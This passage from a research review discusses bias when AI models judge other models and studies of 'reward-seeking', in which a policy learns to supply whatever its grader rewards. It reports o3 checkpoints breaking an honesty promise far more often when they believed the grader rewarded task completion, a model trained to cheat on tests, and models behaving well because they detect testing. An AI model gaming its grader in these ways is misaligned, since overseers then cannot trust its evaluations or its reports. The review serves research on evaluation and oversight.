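Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that probability would be if they kept their accuracies but made unrelated mistakes. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 49% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 3% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If they give the same answer 76% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree only as often as they would if their mistakes were unrelated, and 1 means they always agree.

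Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark a large set of other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity.

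Some of that correlation is legitimate, because a capable judge will resemble other capable models and should mark them highly. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. The bias extended beyond a judge's own model family, so choosing a judge from another company is not enough to avoid it.

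They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The models tested are now old, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test of how models err. But later evidence from a much harder task is consistent with this finding. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, Moshkov and colleagues' graders shared a blind spot with other companies' models.

Mistakes shared between graders can distort a result substantially. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time before and after training, but training changes which mistakes it makes. The training judge accepts a tenth of its wrong answers before training and half of them afterwards. A second model approves every correct answer, 80% of the wrong answers that the training judge accepts, and no others. It would put the policy's accuracy at 63% before training and 76% afterwards, a false gain of almost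 13 points. A grader whose mistakes were unrelated to the training judge's would have reported no change.

Results from a model judge can still be useful evidence. A judge with an answer key or a reference solution is much less likely to share the policy's misconceptions, and small comparisons with human experts can show how far to trust the other results. Researchers could also publish how similar the training judge and the test judge are. Goel and colleagues ask them to release models' answers to individual questions, which would let others calculate this similarity. But if the only evidence that a policy has surpassed its judge comes from a similar judge, the policy may just have learned what such judges overlook.

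The same paper's results support using models that differ from each other inside the training loop as well. Across 12 pairs of models, strong students gained more from weak teachers on tasks where the two differed more. A teacher that differs from its student is more likely to have information that the student lacks.

### A policy that learns to please whatever grades it

Updating a reward can close a loophole once somebody has found it, but it may not help if the policy has learned a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. AI safety researchers call this *reward-seeking*. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A simulated boat that earned points by spinning in circles was reward hacking, although it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeker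 may not hack at all. It might consider rigging a program to pass the tests, decide that the grader would probably notice, and write an honest program instead.

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developers' aims behave identically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards one thing and users or developers want another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The more the copies' behaviour then differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is. Stating the preference in a prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved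 it or recognised that it was being tested.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty to its supervisor or break it to finish some coding work:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
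|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version could be very honest, but only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters such as quotation marks. Their behaviour changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a conflict between two parties, neither of them a grader, so they had not simply become more willing to believe documents. In a second experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests, and the average shift towards the grader was 86 points instead of 33.

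It is uncertain how widely this applies. The size of the trend in o3 varied a lot between evaluations. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, explains mathematically why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. For example, if 10,000 updates are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps on only one kind gets 1,000 of them. With 1,000 kinds, that falls to 10, while a habit that helps everywhere could still benefit from all 10,000.

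An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reaches the same conclusion if thinking about the grader helps the policy on average and if that skill carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Both conditions are open to doubt. One reader objected that task-specific motives might make the best strategies easier to find. Another pointed out that arithmetic also helps on many tasks, so varied training should strengthen useful general skills along with reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

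Neither the o3 experiments nor the framework tested rewards that change during training, so what follows is conjecture. A policy whose rubric changes every few steps faces something like a series of different graders. Habits that suited an old rubric lose their value, which is the purpose of changing it, but a habit of working out the current rubric keeps earning reward. However, a reward that keeps closing loopholes leaves a reward-seeker with fewer ways to score well with bad work.

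Reward-seeking would make the tests in this section harder to interpret, even with an independent grader. A policy that can produce a better answer than its judge may still write the answer the judge expects, and so appear unable to surpass it. It may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues openly described a conflict between the grader and the users, some models sided with the users, and one explained that graders would reward this. A fairer test would train two copies of a policy, one with a fixed reward and one with a changing reward, then use the synthetic documents to measure how much each copy's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.
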